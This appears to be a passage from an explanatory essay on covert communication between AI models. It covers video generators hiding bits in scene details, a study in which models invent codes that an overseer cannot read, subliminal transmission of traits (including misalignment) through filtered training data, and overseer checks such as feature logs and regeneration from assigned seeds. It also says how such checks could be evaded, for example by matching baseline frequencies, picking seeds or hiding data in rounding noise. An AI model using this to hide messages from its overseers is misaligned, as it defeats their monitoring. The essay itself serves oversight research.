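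These figures are illustrations. When a request fails, the video may omit the cup, which does less harm than putting it on the wrong side because the receiver can tell that something is missing. *VTR-Bench* used a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to judge the videos, so its scores already include some reading errors.

More importantly, the limit applies only to a sender who can't check the result. A sender who can discard a shot with the cup on the wrong side and try again needs 1.23 attempts per shot on average, so the generator's errors add computing time instead of reducing capacity. If the sender checks each shot with the same software as the receiver, even consistent misreadings don't corrupt the message, because both parties get the same wrong answer. A video model working in a single pass can't check and retry, but a software agent that uses the model as a tool can.

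### A code that two models share

Two models can develop a code together and, to some extent, guess each other's code. Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested this with a game in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*. Two models see the same ten images in different orders, and the sender describes one image in words for the receiver to pick out. Random guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy.

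In the covert version, the researchers told the sender to invent a language that the receiver could use but an uninformed overseer could not. In some games the receiver got a copy of the language. In others it invented its own from the same images and used that to interpret the message. The overseer, another model, saw the images and the message but read the message as ordinary language. The table gives the results for flags, and each figure is based on 300 rounds.

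| Sender and receiver | Language shared | Languages invented separately | Overseer of the receiver's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o | 98% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Qwen | 94% | 43% | 27% |
| GPT-4o and Pixtral | 88% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen and Qwen | 72% | 59% | 26% |
| Pixtral and Pixtral | 80% | 62% | 22% |

Choosing one of ten images takes 3.3 bits. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine images, a GPT-4o receiver got 3.1 bits with the shared language and 1.5 with its own. The overseer got 0.8 bits, so the language was only partly secret. Fifteen human participants identified 31 per cent of covertly described flags, compared with 85 per cent of those described in ordinary language. Without help, GPT-4o was better than the participants at reading messages written by GPT-4o.

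The result for separately invented languages matters most for oversight, because it suggests that similar models may not need to exchange a codebook. But the invented words often contained hints about the images that a similar model could pick up on. The kitchen code has no such hints, since nothing about a cup on the right suggests 1 rather than 0. With three features, there are 48 ways to choose which value of each feature means 1 and the order in which to read the features, so two parties choosing independently at random have a 1 in 48 chance of agreeing. Similar models might share a habit, such as counting from left to right, which would raise that chance. Carmeli and colleagues did not test codes of this kind.

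The models' messages also looked nothing like innocent communication. GPT-4o described one flag as "Plo Rond Cen", and another description read "r2c2 k8c4". An overseer might not understand these strings but could hardly mistake them for ordinary English, whereas a semantic covert channel has to give the overseer a message that makes complete sense. The study suggests that models can create a shared code when told to, but it does not show that they can hide one in a believable scene. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better at either task.

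### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Hidden transmission between models can also occur without a code. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes one form, called subliminal learning. The researchers gave a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by prompting it to prefer owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything related to the trait, then used the remaining sequences to train a "student" that had started out as the same model. The share of answers in which the student named the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12 per cent to over 60 per cent.

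Harmful tendencies passed on in the same way. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it give harmful answers on other subjects. They then used this model as a teacher and had it generate numbers. They removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the rest. About 10 per cent of that copy's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, for example calling for crime or violence, which was roughly ten times the rate in the control models. When the training data were instead the teacher's filtered solutions to school mathematics problems, about 8 per cent of answers were misaligned, against less than 1 per cent for controls.

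The effect depends on the student and teacher sharing a starting point. Students did not reliably pick up the preferences of teachers built on a different base model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because they began from the same initial weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student starts with the teacher's original weights and learns to imitate the teacher's output, a small training step generally moves it towards the teacher, whatever the data are about.

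Subliminal learning works differently from a code in visible content. In the kitchen clip, the sender can choose any 45 bits, and the receiver reads the message without changing. A subliminal-learning student doesn't read a message. Training adjusts its weights, and it acquires a tendency of the teacher rather than a message chosen by a sender. One experiment showed the difference by putting the same numbers into a model's prompt instead of training on them. The model's preferences did not shift towards the teacher's.

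The two problems also call for different precautions. Someone reviewing the kitchen clip can at least list the cup's positions, but listing the numbers would not reveal the teacher's preference for owls. Cloud and colleagues recommend tracking where training data and models come from. Their main experiments used numbers, code and written reasoning, and a smaller one used a network that classifies handwritten digits. It is still an open question whether a video model could pass on a trait through the clips it generates. Even for text, Nature Asia reports that the mechanism needs further study and that the researchers consider the traits they tested simplistic.

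### A reason to send a message

In Carmeli and colleagues' game, the instructions gave the models a reason for secrecy. When it was not told to invent a language, GPT-4o produced new words almost only when it had to describe an image in a single word. A lack of space explains this better than a wish to hide anything. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists steganography among the risks of groups of language-model agents, but a risk in text does not establish the same risk in video.

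Training a video generator to match prompts and produce convincing pictures doesn't reward it for encoding messages in details such as the position of a cup. It could be rewarded for this if developers trained it together with a second model on a task that required the two to share information. A language model that writes prompts for a generator could also have its own incentive to encode messages, which the generator would simply render. Both possibilities are inferences from how training works.

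None of the studies described here reports a video model hiding a message in scene content without being instructed to. The studies weren't designed to look for this, so the absence of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

### Logging scene features

An overseer could look for such cases by using software to record the features of every shot, then testing the records statistically across many clips. If honest makers put the cup on the left 70 per cent of the time and the software reads every position correctly, the test described earlier needs about 125 cup positions. If the software misreads one position in 20, the test needs about 155. If it misreads one in five, the records for honest clips show the cup on the left only 62 per cent of the time, and the test needs about 365 positions, or 24 kitchen clips.

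It is harder to decide what to compare the log with. Object placement differs between generators and changes with each new version, so a shift in cup positions may only reflect an update. It also depends on the prompt, since a customer who sells left-handed kitchenware may want every cup on the left. A useful baseline would come from the same version of the generator and similar prompts. But if that version always hides messages, the baseline will contain them too, and the comparison will not reveal them. The test will also miss a sender who keeps each cup position as frequent as it is in videos without hidden messages.

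Even if no test raises an alarm, an overseer with a feature log could later search thousands of old clips for a newly discovered code without rewatching them, provided the log included the right feature. The Pueblo crew's captors had no such log and had to recheck all their films.

### Running a generation again

A second check is to generate the video again. A diffusion model starts from random noise, which a computer produces from a number called the seed. With the same model, prompt, settings and seed, it should produce essentially the same video. If the overseer records all four and the new video matches the original, nobody moved the cup afterwards or used a different prompt. A precise enough comparison should also expose a system such as SemVideoSte, which alters latent values during generation.

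A repeated generation may not match the original clip exactly, because graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time and round the results differently. The overseer therefore has to allow small differences, and a sender could hide some invisible data within them. A visible change, such as a cup on the other side of the sink, would normally stand out. Repeating every generation would roughly double the computation, but spot checks can catch repeated tampering. If a sender has altered 50 clips and the overseer repeats a random 5 per cent of all clips, the chance of checking at least one altered clip is 92 per cent.

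Re-running the generation cannot reveal choices that the sender made before it began. Suppose the recorded prompt lists all 15 kitchen shots and specifies the side the cup is on, the light and the length for each. The repeated video will contain the same 45 bits as the original and pass the check. The check confirms that the prompt produced the video, but not that the prompt is free of hidden messages. It would also miss a hidden tendency in the model itself, which would appear in both versions.

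If the sender also chooses the seed, they can try several until the cup lands on the right and record that one. Regenerating the video from it will then produce a match. An overseer can prevent this by assigning the seed after the sender submits the prompt. The sender could still reword the prompt to get another attempt, so the overseer would need to record abandoned attempts as well as finished clips.

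Finding choices in the prompt requires comparing it with the customer's request. This is easier than inspecting the video, because the position is unambiguous in a phrase like "cup to the right of the sink". If the customer asked only for a woman making tea and a language model specified which side of the sink the cup was on in every shot, those additions show where a message could be. They don't show that there is one, since a detailed shot list also helps keep a video consistent.
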